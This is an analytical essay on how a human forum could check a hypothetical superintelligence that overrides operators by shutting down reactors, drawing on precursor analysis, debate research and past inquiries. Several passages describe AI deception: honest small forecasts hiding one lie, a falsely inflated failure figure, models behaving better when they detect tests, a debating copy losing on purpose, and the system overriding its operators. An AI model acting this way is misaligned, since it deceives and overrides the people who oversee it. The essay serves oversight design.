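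AI systems are probably close to the best humans at forecasting on ordinary questions, but the forecast behind an override is a conditional one, about what would happen if the reactors stayed in operation. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. A superintelligence would presumably understand such questions, but its record on ordinary ones would not prove that it did.

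### From small cases to a rare disaster

All of these records come from events common enough to score. Epoch AI describes ForecastBench as mixing questions from prediction markets with questions generated from databases, such as economic statistics. A system could be calibrated on these questions and on 1,000 water pumps, yet be badly wrong about a kind of accident that has never happened.

Even a system that is nearly always right can be wrong about most of its overrides. Suppose it watches 1,010 hazards, 1,000 with a real risk of 0.1% and 10 with a real risk of 12%. It forecasts the 10 dangerous ones correctly but also forecasts 12% for 2% of the safe ones. It would then forecast 12% for 30 hazards, and 20 of those forecasts would be false alarms. The average risk across the 30 would be about 4%, which is below the trigger. Yet 98% of all its forecasts would be correct, and if every hazard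 resolved, the 20 errors would raise its expected Brier penalty only from about 0.0020 to 0.0023.

The forum should therefore score high-probability forecasts separately from low-probability ones. But high-probability forecasts of catastrophe can't be checked once someone acts on them, so the forum would have to score high-probability forecasts about pumps instead and assume that the system makes the same kinds of mistake about reactors.

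That assumption fails if the system behaves differently when it knows people are checking. Experiments in 2025 found that leading AI models could often tell a test from ordinary use, though less reliably than people could, and that some misbehaved less when they believed they were being tested. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in a test, and most were apparently trying to fool its scorer. None of this evidence concerns forecasts, but a superintelligence would probably recognise tests better than any of these models.

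Choosing the holdout cases at random would help only within a group of similar cases. The system may be unable to predict which pumps the operators will leave alone, but it can distinguish a pump from a reactor whose failure might kill 20,000 people. A system seeking power over the electricity supply could forecast honestly about pumps for years and then lie once about the reactors. Its record would look the same as an honest system's until it lied.

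People could try to check the system's forecasts by giving it invented data about a dangerous reactor. They would know the right answer because they had built the danger into the data, and they could repeat the test many times without risking lives. But the data would be hard to make convincing, because real sensors drift and fail in particular ways and the system could compare the readings with its other information about the plant.

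A bad record on small cases would be a good reason to suspend the system's authority, because if it cannot predict how pumps will behave, nobody has reason to trust its forecasts about reactors. A good record deserves less weight, especially on claims the system knows nobody can check. Suppose the system believes that the steel has a 30% chance of being cracked and that cracked steel has a 10% chance of failing. The risk is then 3%, and the charter would forbid a shutdown. The system could report the 30% honestly, since inspectors will look at the steel, but claim that cracked steel has a 40% chance of failing. Every forecast whose outcome became known might then be accurate, and the forum could find the lie only by examining the system's reasons for the 40%.

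## The duty to justify an override to people who may not follow the reasons

The sealed record contains the system's reasons for the 40% figure, but only in raw form. Someone who lost power for eight weeks could read millions of sensor readings without learning why the system closed the reactors.

The system therefore also owes the people it overrode a justification, which is a shorter argument addressed to them. It should show that the risk had reached the trigger and that milder measures would not have been enough. It should also state what evidence would have led the system to leave the reactors running, to show that the decision depended on the evidence.

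Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that those who govern owe explanations mainly to the political community that authorised them, as well as to the people a particular decision affects. Citizens who can't tell whether someone is using power within the agreed limits can't enforce those limits. The explanation must let a reasonably competent citizen judge whether the power was used properly and by someone entitled to use it. In the reactor case, the system would owe an explanation to everyone who lives under the charter, as well as to the operators and the bereaved families.

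Lazar wants citizens to be able to find out which rules a decision followed, what evidence it used, and whether a small change in the data would have reversed it. They don't need to understand every technical detail to do this. In Australia's "Robodebt" scandal, an automated system sent thousands of people debt notices for benefits it had supposedly overpaid. A court case revealed that the system had averaged people's incomes, a rule it should not have applied, and people could see the problem without advanced mathematics.

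Lazar also distinguishes a mere justification, which shows that an act was permissible, from an explanation of how and why someone decided on it. If inspectors found badly cracked steel, that might show closing the reactors was permissible, but the system would still have to explain why it closed them.

One objection to this duty is that results matter more than explanations, since most patients would choose a drug that works over one that doctors understand. Lazar replies that trials can measure how well the drug works, and that patients often have good reason to trust their doctors. He contrasts this with a judge who keeps a defendant in jail because an algorithm predicts another arrest. Nobody can check what the defendant would have done if released. Nobody can check what would have happened without an override either, so the drug example is a poor argument for leaving an override unexplained.

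### A justification for the reactor shutdown

With a few invented details added, a justification that the system published ten days into the shutdown might read:

> To the operators, the families of those who have died in the outages, and the public: The system has closed all 40 reactors of one design. The charter allows this if there is at least a 5% chance, within a year, of an accident that kills 20,000 people. The system estimates the chance at 12%, because scans suggest a 30% chance that the steel is cracked and tests suggest a 40% chance that cracked steel would fail within the year. The outages will kill about 75 people in two weeks, or 300 if they last for eight. Inspectors will report on the steel by the end of the second week. If it is sound, the reactors will restart. Otherwise, the system will ask the legislature to extend the shutdown for repairs. The expected number of deaths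 under this plan is about 140. Closing only 10 reactors during the inspection would have raised that number to about 180, because the other 30 might have failed. Running the reactors at lower pressure would have reduced the risk only to 7%. The operators had already seen the scans and chosen to keep running, so another warning would probably not have been enough. One engineer puts the risk at 0.1%, because she thinks the marks on the scans are harmless. If she is right, this shutdown is a mistake. The system would not have acted if it had put the chance of cracks below 12.5%, or the chance that cracked steel would fail below about 17%, because either would have brought the risk under 5%. The 40% figure is the weakest part of this case, because no inspection can confirm it.

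A citizen could follow this in a few minutes, check the arithmetic and see whom to ask for a second opinion. But the 40% summarises a long calculation about steel, pumps and operators, which a citizen cannot check from the notice. The forum would need to see the calculation itself, and might not be able to follow it.

### Reasons that people could not follow

Rost distinguishes two obstacles to understanding a system's reasons. One is opacity, which means that people can't get access to the reasoning. For example, some US judges consulted a program called COMPAS when sentencing offenders, but its developer kept the workings secret. The program was a simple statistical model that experts could have understood if they had been allowed to see it. Modern AI systems are opaque partly because people lack tools for reading their internal calculations, and researchers may be able to build better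 ones.

Incomprehensibility means that people could not follow the reasoning even with full access to it. Better tools would not solve this, because the limit is in the human mind. A 200-page court judgment is hard to read, but a diligent reader can follow it because judges and readers think in broadly the same way. Rost expects a superintelligence's reasoning to be incomprehensible, since its advantage would come from thinking in ways that people can't. Restricting it to reasoning people could follow would remove that advantage. He concedes that the distinction between opacity and incomprehensibility is debatable, and that if the problem turned out to be only opacity, engineering could solve it.

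Rost's argument leaves some room for hope, because people can often check an answer they could not have found. A computer can take years to find the two large prime numbers that multiply to give a third number, but anyone with a calculator that handles large numbers can confirm the answer. A superintelligence might discover a danger in a way people cannot follow, then produce an argument for it that engineers could check. That argument would help the forum decide whether the risk had reached the trigger. In Lazar's terms, however, the argument might be a mere justification, because it would not show why the system acted.

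The options may also be beyond human understanding. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, points out that nobody can give an example of an option that humans could not have dreamed of, so he imagines humans who serve ants. In one story, the humans may take only actions that ants would recognise. When a fungus strikes, they can lead infected ants away from the colony but can't make an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. In another story, humans have more freedom and get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on farms to kill. The ants would hate this if they understood it, but they have no concept of a farm.

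This makes it hard to show that milder measures would not have been enough. The best alternative to a shutdown might be something the system could not describe to the forum, like the antifungal. A charter could require the system to take only actions that people understand, such as closing a reactor. People would then know what it had done, but they might sometimes suffer a disaster that an action they did not understand would have prevented.

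Conitzer considers the possibility that superintelligence will not be so far beyond us. It might understand every subject about as well as a gifted person could understand one after a lifetime of study. People could then contribute usefully to its decisions with enough effort and help. He doubts this, partly because people still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century of work on it. How well people can follow the reasons for an override may also depend on the danger. Engineers already study cracked steel, so they could probably follow much of a good argument about it, but they would have far more trouble with a warning based on undiscovered physics.

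### Evidence left out

Even if every sentence in the notice were true, it could mislead people by omission. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reports that in earlier experiments where one advocate argued for an answer, many of the human judges' errors arose because the advocate obscured relevant evidence.

In 1981 the economist Paul Milgrom showed how a sceptical audience can sometimes force a speaker to reveal everything. Suppose the forum knows that the system has scanned all 40 reactors and can withhold a scan but not fake one. The system presents 12 scans that show cracks. The forum assumes that the other 28 show sound steel, which is the worst result for the system's case. The system therefore gains nothing by hiding scans of sound steel, and it would weaken its case by hiding any that showed cracks.

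This fails if the forum does not know what evidence the system holds, because 12 scans of cracked steel might be all the scans there are or 12 out of 400. Suppose the forum thinks there is a 50% chance that the system ran another test on the steel, and that half of such tests would count against the shutdown. A system that reveals only helpful results will report nothing if it ran no other test (a 50% chance) or got an unhelpful result (25%), so when it reports nothing, there is a one-in-three chance that it is hiding a result. The forum would therefore usually be wrong to treat silence as concealment, but never doing so would reward systems that hide results.

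In 1986 Milgrom and John Roberts found that a sceptical audience can rely on a single speaker if it is well informed about the relevant facts and about what the speaker wants. If it is not, rival speakers can compensate when their interests are sufficiently opposed. A forum facing a superintelligence might not know what kinds of evidence exist, or which results would count against the shutdown. Automatic logs and numbered files would help the forum notice missing documents. The charter could also require that the operators have full access to the record and be paid to look for evidence against the system.

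### A very persuasive witness

If the forum chose to question the system directly, as a court questions a witness, the system could persuade the forum without being right. AI systems are already more persuasive than expert humans in at least one setting.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. They measured how much further each kind of persuader moved opinions than a chat about an unrelated subject did:

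| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 10 |

In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21p, compared with 7p for professional canvassers.

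The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or 12 when the researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages. People were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

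A trained panel might be harder to persuade than the paid volunteers in Hackenburg and colleagues' online survey. The conversations were also written, and concerned policies rather than engineering. An oral hearing would slow the system down, which might reduce its advantage, but the study did not test this. A superintelligence might also need only 12 claims if it could choose the ones that would work best on a particular judge.

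The forum should therefore take the system's main evidence in writing, limit its length and have engineers check each claim before the panel hears any argument. A later hearing could deal with specific questions, with time to check the answers before anyone votes. But these limits could also prevent an honest system from explaining a complicated danger.

The AI's persuasive effect had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. That is little help under the charter's deadlines, because the legislature might have to vote on renewing the shutdown only four days after receiving the system's full reasons.

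### Claims broken into small checks

People can also reduce a persuasive speaker's influence by ignoring the overall argument and checking its parts. Zhang and colleagues describe an organiser checking a conference schedule for conflicts. She picks one requirement at random and compares it with the room and speaker records. If there are *J* requirements and at least one conflict, each check has at least a 1 in *J* chance of finding one, however clever the AI that wrote the schedule. She repeats this until enough checks have passed, and rejects the schedule if any fails.

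The forum could treat the calculation behind the 40% figure in the same way. If a tenth of its steps were false, 29 random checks would find at least one false step about 95% of the time. If only one step in 1,000 were false, they would find a false step about 3% of the time, and a single false step might raise the calculated chance of failure from 10% to 40%.

More checks are not always better, because people make mistakes. If engineers wrongly reject a true step 1% of the time, a correct calculation has about a 25% chance of failing at least one of 29 checks. Zhang and colleagues show that a review can meet its targets for both wrong approvals and wrong rejections only if people do each check reliably enough. They also report an earlier experiment in which each judge saw a single step of an argument. The judges caught some bad arguments but often disagreed about individual steps, and their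 combined verdicts were unreliable.

The main weakness of this method is that the steps can all be true and still leave something out. Engineers could confirm every line of a calculation about cracks without noticing that it ignored a safety valve. Someone with a reason to find omissions has to look for them.

### Debate before a human judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Each attacks the weakest part of the other's case, which narrows the dispute to a point the judge can decide. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), a judge who can solve only fairly easy problems could, in theory, use a long enough debate to certify answers to any problem in PSPACE. This much larger class contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it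 takes.

The theory had a problem with obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater builds a case so complicated that the opponent can't find the flaw in a reasonable time. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, propose rules to prevent this. One debater, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller ones. The other, Bob, can dispute one of these, or win by showing that her case would fail if she had made only a few small errors.

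Suppose Alice says that most of the research papers on a subject, two-thirds of them, support her. If most do not, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her by checking one of her supporting papers at random. If she claims only 50 papers out of 99, a single error could eliminate her majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules therefore forbid her from relying on such a narrow majority.

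The reactor notice leaves some room for error, because the chance of cracks would have to fall from 30% to below 12.5% before the risk dropped under the trigger. But a true warning might depend on a single sensor reading, and an honest system could not defend that warning under these rules. Li and colleagues prove that no other rules could do substantially better on the same kind of problem without assuming more about how human judgement works.

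Experiments with human judges give debate some support. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology, and arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken belief about the subject. Reading a debate between two copies of an AI model raised the share of correct answers from 41% to 58%. Questioning a single AI that argued for one side did not help; accuracy went from 51% to 49%.

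Groups did better when their members' separate votes were combined. When the researchers gave more weight to confident members, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy further, so a forum's members should probably vote before they talk to one another. Even so, the best method in the experiment got about a third of the answers wrong.

A stronger system would be harder to judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four kinds of oversight. Debate did best at a given gap in ability, but all four did worse as the system under review became stronger.

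Debate also needs a capable opponent that tries to win. If the superintelligence argued against a weaker AI, it might win even if it was wrong. If it argued against a copy of itself, both might aim to preserve AI systems' power to override people, and the copy could lose on purpose. The forum would then hear a lively argument in which neither side mentioned the best evidence against the shutdown.

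### Advisers for the forum

The forum could also use its own AI systems to check the record for mistakes. These systems could review far more material than people can, but the forum would have to decide how far to trust them.

Carro and colleagues found that AI judges gained much less consistently from debate than people did. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%. They also set up panels in which some AI members began with correct beliefs and others with mistaken ones. On three-member panels of copies of one model, outnumbered members gave up a correct answer 26% of the time and a wrong one 18% of the time.

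Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels of different models from 58% to 64%. It did not improve panels of seven copies of the same model, and expanding panels from three to seven members made no significant difference to final accuracy. A forum would therefore gain more from different advisers than from more copies of the same one.

Even advisers from different companies can share errors. If three advisers each have a 20% chance of missing a flaw, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is less than 1%. If their mistakes all come from the same wrong theory of how steel cracks, the chance is still 20%. The forum could not tell from the advisers' agreement which case it was in.

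An AI adviser built by the system's developer might also protect the developer, while one built by a competitor might exaggerate the system's faults. Whoever built it, an AI adviser might favour verdicts that gave AI systems more authority. The forum could choose advisers with opposed interests, keep them from communicating and plant errors in their files to see which errors they report. An adviser that reported every planted error could still miss, or choose not to report, a mistake that no human would have thought to plant.

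## Estimating what would have happened without the override

A forum can check the system's calculation for mistakes and still not know what the answer should have been. The 40% describes a year in which the reactors kept running. That year never took place, so someone has to estimate what would have happened in it. Engineers, atmospheric scientists and epidemiologists already make estimates like this, because the disasters they study are rare or because people prevented them.

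### Starting from the plant as inspectors found it

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, began a programme in 1979 to estimate how close plants had come to disaster. It had just dealt with the accident at Three Mile Island. Its method, precursor analysis, works roughly like this:

1. Plant owners report faults and unplanned shutdowns, and a contractor screens out the reports that matter least.
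2. Analysts take a computer model of the plant that contains the combinations of failures that could damage the reactor core.
3. They enter the failures that really happened as certain, and leave everything else with its usual chance of failing.
4. They calculate the probability that the core would have been damaged.

If a fault was present but no accident began, the analysts calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. If an event such as a power cut did occur at the plant, they calculate the probability that it would have led to core damage. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* defines a precursor as an event for which this probability or increase is at least about 1 in a million. The threshold is 1 in 10,000 for an "important" precursor and 1 in 1,000 for a "significant" one.

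Most reports fall far below these levels. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), plants filed 165 reports in 2024, and analysts identified 10 precursors. But the estimated risk can be high. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, workers kept the core cool with improvised repairs. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, NRC later estimated a 39% chance of core damage if another fire disabled as much equipment.

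### The hole at Davis-Besse

The best-known precursor began with an argument about whether to shut down the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. In 2001, inspectors at a South Carolina plant found cracks in the nozzles, metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC asked the owners of similar plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. Inspection required shutting down the reactor, and FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it refuelled at the end of March.

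NRC staff thought Davis-Besse was probably leaking, because all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks. A memo to the NRC commissioners announced an order to close the plant by the end of the year, but the agency never issued the order. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes a "Catch-22". NRC believed it needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown, and it could get that proof only by shutting the plant down. NRC agreed to let the reactor run until 16 February.

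The agency had estimated a 1 in 50 chance per year that a nozzle would crack and cause a serious leak, and a 1 in 370 chance that such a leak would damage the core. Together, these put the chance of core damage during the seven extra weeks at about 1 in 200,000, although NRC officials later disputed having used that figure.

In March 2002, with the reactor shut down, FirstEnergy found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid. Leaking cooling water, which contains boric acid, had been eating away the six-inch steel for years while the reactor ran without an accident. Only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the water, and it had begun to bulge. Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002) reports the view that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would have closed the plant immediately if it had known about the hole.

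The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) concluded that the plant's defects had raised the probability of core damage by 6 in 1,000 over the year before the discovery. To get this figure, the analysts started from experts' judgements of how large the hole had been a year earlier, simulated many ways the corrosion could have spread, and counted how often the lining burst. The lining held in about 80% of the simulated years. Most bursts caused only small leaks, but 2.6% of the simulated years ended in a large one.

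After a large leak, the plant's pumps would have had to draw the spilled water from a pit called the sump and send it back over the core. Inspectors had found paint and debris in the building that could have blocked the sump's screen. The analysts estimated a 20% chance of a blockage and an 80% chance that the pumps would then fail. Multiplying 2.6% by 20% and 80% gives about 0.4%, which is two-thirds of the total.

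They also repeated the calculation with some of the defects left out. For one year of running, the results were:

| Defects included | Increase in the probability of core damage |
|---|---|
| Cracked nozzles only | 5 in 100,000 |
| Damaged lid, with normal emergency cooling | 6 in 10,000 |
| Damaged lid, debris near the sump and faulty pumps | 6 in 1,000 |

The analysts got about 6 in a million for cracked nozzles alone over six weeks, close to the 2001 estimate. That estimate was therefore about right for the danger it covered, but far too low for the plant because it left out the corrosion.

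Whether a shutdown would have been justified depends on what NRC could have known in 2001. GAO's consultants thought NRC should have anticipated the corrosion, since French plants had already had it. GAO itself could not judge whether NRC had decided reasonably, because the agency had not documented how it reached that decision.

NRC's inspector general reported that the agency had made the decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, the agency's chairman, Meserve (2003), accepted part of one finding and called the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". GAO found nothing in the records to support or refute the inspector general's claim about cost.

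Precursor analysis depends heavily on expert judgement. NRC's standard models had long given the sump a 1 in 20,000 chance of failing. If the analysts had kept that figure instead of raising it to 20% for a large leak, the total would have been 2 in 1,000. Other assumptions gave results as high as 4 in 100, though NRC considered the most extreme of them unrealistic.

The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) notes that NRC designed the programme mainly to measure the risk from all plants together. Mistakes in individual cases may partly cancel out in a total, but a forum judging one override has only one case. The forum would also need to work faster than NRC, which finished its analysis almost three years after FirstEnergy found the hole.

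### An event tree for the reactor case

Analysts usually set out such a calculation as an event tree, which starts with a fault and branches at each point where something could go right or wrong. They find the probability of any path by multiplying the probabilities of the branches along it.

In the reactor case, the system put the chance of cracked steel at 30%. Suppose its 40% chance that cracked steel would cause a disaster came from a 50% chance that a cracked vessel would burst within the year and an 80% chance that the emergency cooling would then fail. The forum's engineers accept every figure except the last, which they put at 20%. The tree then has four endings:

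| What happens | System's estimate | Engineers' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Steel is sound | 70% | 70% |
| Steel is cracked, but no vessel bursts | 15% | 15% |
| A vessel bursts, and the cooling works | 3% | 12% |
| A vessel bursts, and the cooling fails | **12%** | **3%** |

Changing one branch lowers the estimated risk from well above the 5% trigger to below it. At 3%, the shutdown would still have saved 600 lives in expectation and caused 300 deaths, but the charter did not allow a shutdown below 5%.

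On this tree, the risk reaches 5% if the cooling has at least a one-in-three chance of failing. The forum therefore only has to find out whether the true chance is above or below one-third, rather than choose between 80% and 20%. Engineers can test that by building a copy of the sump and running debris through it. FirstEnergy did something similar with the Davis-Besse pumps, and found that some would soon fail in water containing even a little fibre.

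Even if the test showed the cooling was reliable, the forum would have to ask whether the system could have known this before the shutdown.

Other disagreements are about other branches of the tree. The engineer who put the risk at 0.1% thought the marks on the scans were harmless. If she accepted the rest of the system's tree, she must have put the chance of cracked steel at only 0.25%. Inspecting the steel would largely settle her dispute with the system, but it would not help settle the one about the cooling.

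The tree's most serious mistake may be leaving out the chance that the operators would have noticed a small leak and shut down before a vessel burst. If that chance was 50%, the system's estimate would fall from 12% to 6%, and the engineers' from 3% to 1.5%. Engineers can measure how steel cracks, but it is much harder to estimate what the operators would have done without the override.

### Simulating the world that people avoided

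Scientists can also simulate what would have happened if people had not acted. This works best when the outcome depends on physics, as with the ozone layer.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators and spray cans. They release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it destroys the ozone that blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world without those limits in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* They let CFC production grow by 3% a year in a model that combined atmospheric chemistry with winds and temperatures.

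The simulated world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The hole that opens over Antarctica each spring became permanent, and in the 2050s ozone also collapsed in part of the atmosphere above the tropics. The radiation that causes sunburn more than doubled in northern summers.

Nobody can observe that world, but there are good reasons to believe in something like it. Chemists can measure in a laboratory how fast chlorine destroys ozone. Aircraft measurements showed high levels of reactive chlorine in the parts of the Antarctic hole where ozone was disappearing. The damage had also started before the limits took effect, so scientists could compare their models with real losses, and the simulation extended damage that people had already seen.

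The weak part is the 3% growth rate, which depends on an assumption about how people would have behaved. Without a treaty, governments might still have acted separately, as the United States did when it banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978. Consumers might have stopped buying products that contained CFCs once skin cancer increased. Slower growth would have delayed the ozone losses, perhaps by decades, but the gases would have destroyed ozone in the same way.

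Estimates of how many lives COVID-19 lockdowns saved rest much more on assumptions about people. *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (Flaxman et al., 2020) studied 11 countries up to early May 2020. It worked backwards from recorded deaths to estimate how many people had caught the virus and how quickly it had spread, then calculated how many would have died if it had kept spreading at its original rate. It concluded that restrictions had averted about 3.1 million deaths, and that lockdowns had slowed the virus the most.

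That comparison assumes that people would have gone on as normal while hospitals filled up, but many would have stayed at home without an order. Goolsbee and Syverson, in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2020), used phone data to study visits to American businesses that spring. Visits fell by 60%, and legal restrictions accounted for only 7 percentage points of that.

Small differences in behaviour matter because infections multiply. If each infected person infects 3.8 others, one case leads to about 790 new infections in the fifth round. If caution lowers 3.8 to 2, one case leads to 32 in that round.

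Soltesz and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of interventions on COVID-19*, objected that countries had introduced restrictions too close together in time for the model to separate the restrictions' effects. Sweden never had a lockdown, yet the virus slowed there too. The model fitted this slowdown by giving Sweden's ban on public events a large effect that similar bans did not have elsewhere.

*Effect estimates of COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical interventions are non-robust and highly model-dependent* (Chin and colleagues, 2021) compared this model with another Imperial College London model, which used data on people's movements. It found that lockdowns had a large benefit in the first model and little or none in the second, which fitted the data better.

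These criticisms show that a model can match every recorded death and still be unreliable about what would have happened without lockdowns, because the records come only from the world in which governments acted. They don't show that lockdowns saved nobody.

A simulation of the reactors would have to model both physical processes and people. The growth of cracks and the flow of cooling water are more like the ozone problem, and engineers can test models of both on real steel and pumps. The operators' behaviour is more like the lockdown problem, so the forum should ask for separate results with careless, ordinary and alert operators. If the risk stays above 5% in all three, uncertainty about the operators does not affect whether the trigger was met.

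### Comparing with places that did not act

A forum could avoid much of this modelling if other places had faced the same danger and taken no action. It would compare what happened there, adjusting for any other differences.

In the 1990s, many computer programs stored years as two digits and could treat 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies feared failures in banks, power grids and hospitals, and the research firm Gartner estimated that repairs would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Countries that had spent much less, such as Italy, Russia and South Korea, also had few serious problems.

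Sceptics took this as evidence that much of the money had been wasted. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that organisations could have left their less critical systems alone and repaired whatever broke. He pointed out that schools and small businesses that had prepared little had mostly been fine.

Defenders of the repairs reply that the places were too different to compare. Countries with fewer computers had less to lose, which may be why they spent less. Software companies also sent corrected programs to customers everywhere, and late starters could learn from the early ones, so a country could spend almost nothing and still run on repaired software.

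In 2000, an unfixed Y2K bug caused a hospital computer in Sheffield to miscalculate pregnant women's ages and give more than 150 of them wrong results for the risk of Down's syndrome. But we cannot tell from this one case how many similar errors people prevented by fixing the bug in other computers.

The comparison supports Quiggin more strongly on ordinary office systems than on banks or power grids, since few countries left their banks or grids wholly unrepaired. Programmers had a better test for critical systems, which was to set the clock forward on an unrepaired copy and watch what happened.

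In the reactor case, the forum might look at a neighbouring country that kept 10 reactors of the same design running. A safe year there would give critics little evidence that the shutdown had been unnecessary, because 10 reactors would carry only about a quarter of the risk from 40. Even if the system was right, the 10 reactors would have about a 97% chance of a safe year.

The neighbouring country would probably have heard the warning too. If its operators lowered the pressure or watched more closely for leaks, the forum could no longer use their reactors to see what happens when nobody acts. If both countries' reactor vessels came from the same manufacturer, the forum would learn more from inspecting the steel in the neighbour's vessels than from counting the neighbour's accidents.

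### Who builds the model

All these methods require building a model or choosing a comparison, and a superintelligence would probably do both better than anyone else. But if the forum checked the system's forecast with the system's own model, it would get the same 12% back, and that agreement would be no evidence that either the model or the forecast was right.

A milder version of this happened at Davis-Besse. One of the two numbers that NRC multiplied in 2001, the 1 in 370 chance that a leak would damage the core, came from FirstEnergy. If that figure was ten times too low, NRC's result would be too, however carefully it had worked out the other number.

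NRC's precursor work is supposed to be independent of its licensing decisions, and the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) quotes a 1998 instruction from the commissioners to preserve this independence. Plant owners can still comment. NRC sent its draft on Davis-Besse to the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, at the same time as to its own reviewers. A forum could likewise let the superintelligence point out mistakes in the estimate but not write it.

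Engineers could rebuild the model from the raw data without seeing the system's version. This would expose errors in the system's code and any number it had chosen to get the answer it wanted. They would have to rebuild every branch, because a team that recalculated the estimate for the steel but reused the system's 80% for the cooling would get 12% again. A rebuilt model could still contain the same theoretical mistakes as the original, and it would leave out any danger that only the system had noticed.

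The sealed record should also include a working copy of the system's model. Engineers could change one number in the copy at a time to see which ones the answer depends on. They could also test the copy on steel samples that a laboratory had broken in secret, so that the system could not have fitted the model to the results. But a copy of a biased model would have the same bias, and good predictions about steel samples would be little evidence of how well the model predicts the operators' behavior.

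Having rival teams make the estimate would show how much it depends on who makes it. Like the forum's advisers, the teams should work separately. Suppose three teams accept the rest of the tree but put the chance of a cooling failure at 20%, 30% and 50%. Their totals are 3%, 4.5% and 7.5%, which fall on both sides of the trigger. Averaging them gives exactly 5%, but would hide why the teams disagree. The forum would do better to ask the teams what evidence would change their minds about the cooling, and then get it.

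None of this would help much if only the system could understand the model. People could run a frozen copy and change its inputs, but they could not tell whether the model had left something out. The forum should then treat the result as the system's own claim and ask human engineers for a cruder estimate for comparison. If the engineers' model gave 6% and the system's gave 12%, both estimates would be above the trigger, and the forum could leave the difference unexplained. If the engineers got 3%, which is below the trigger, the case would depend on a part of the model that only the system could check.

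## How past inquiries judged claims of averted disaster

Governments also claim to have prevented disasters, and official inquiries sometimes check these claims. Four such inquiries tested claims about phone records, interrogation, a protest and a war. The investigators relied mostly on documents and, in Iraq, on a physical search, rather than building models as engineers and scientists do to estimate averted harm. They tended to ask a narrower question than whether a disaster would have happened.

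### Phone records and the concrete-difference test

In June 2013, newspapers used documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor, to reveal that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. The records covered who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The intelligence agencies responded with a list of 54 counterterrorism cases in which they claimed surveillance had "contributed to a success story". But the phone records had played a part in only 12 of the cases. The other 42 involved only a second programme, which targeted foreigners abroad.

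Members of Congress and President Obama asked a five-member oversight board to investigate. The board is an independent agency within the executive branch, and no more than three of its members may belong to the same party. The intelligence agencies gave it classified briefings and documents, and the NSA demonstrated the programme. The board showed the agencies parts of its draft on how well the programme worked, but not its conclusions, to catch factual mistakes.

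The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) considers what the phone records achieved in each of the 12 cases, and whether investigators could have got the same result by requesting only the records of particular suspects. The board sorted the results into seven kinds of success, and counted some cases more than once:

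| Kind of success | Cases |
|---|---|
| Showing that a foreign suspect or plot had no US contacts | 5 |
| Adding or confirming details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Helping investigators rank urgent leads | 4 |
| Identifying an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Discovering that a known suspect had entered the US | 0 |
| Discovering a plot | 0 |
| Disrupting a plot | 0 |

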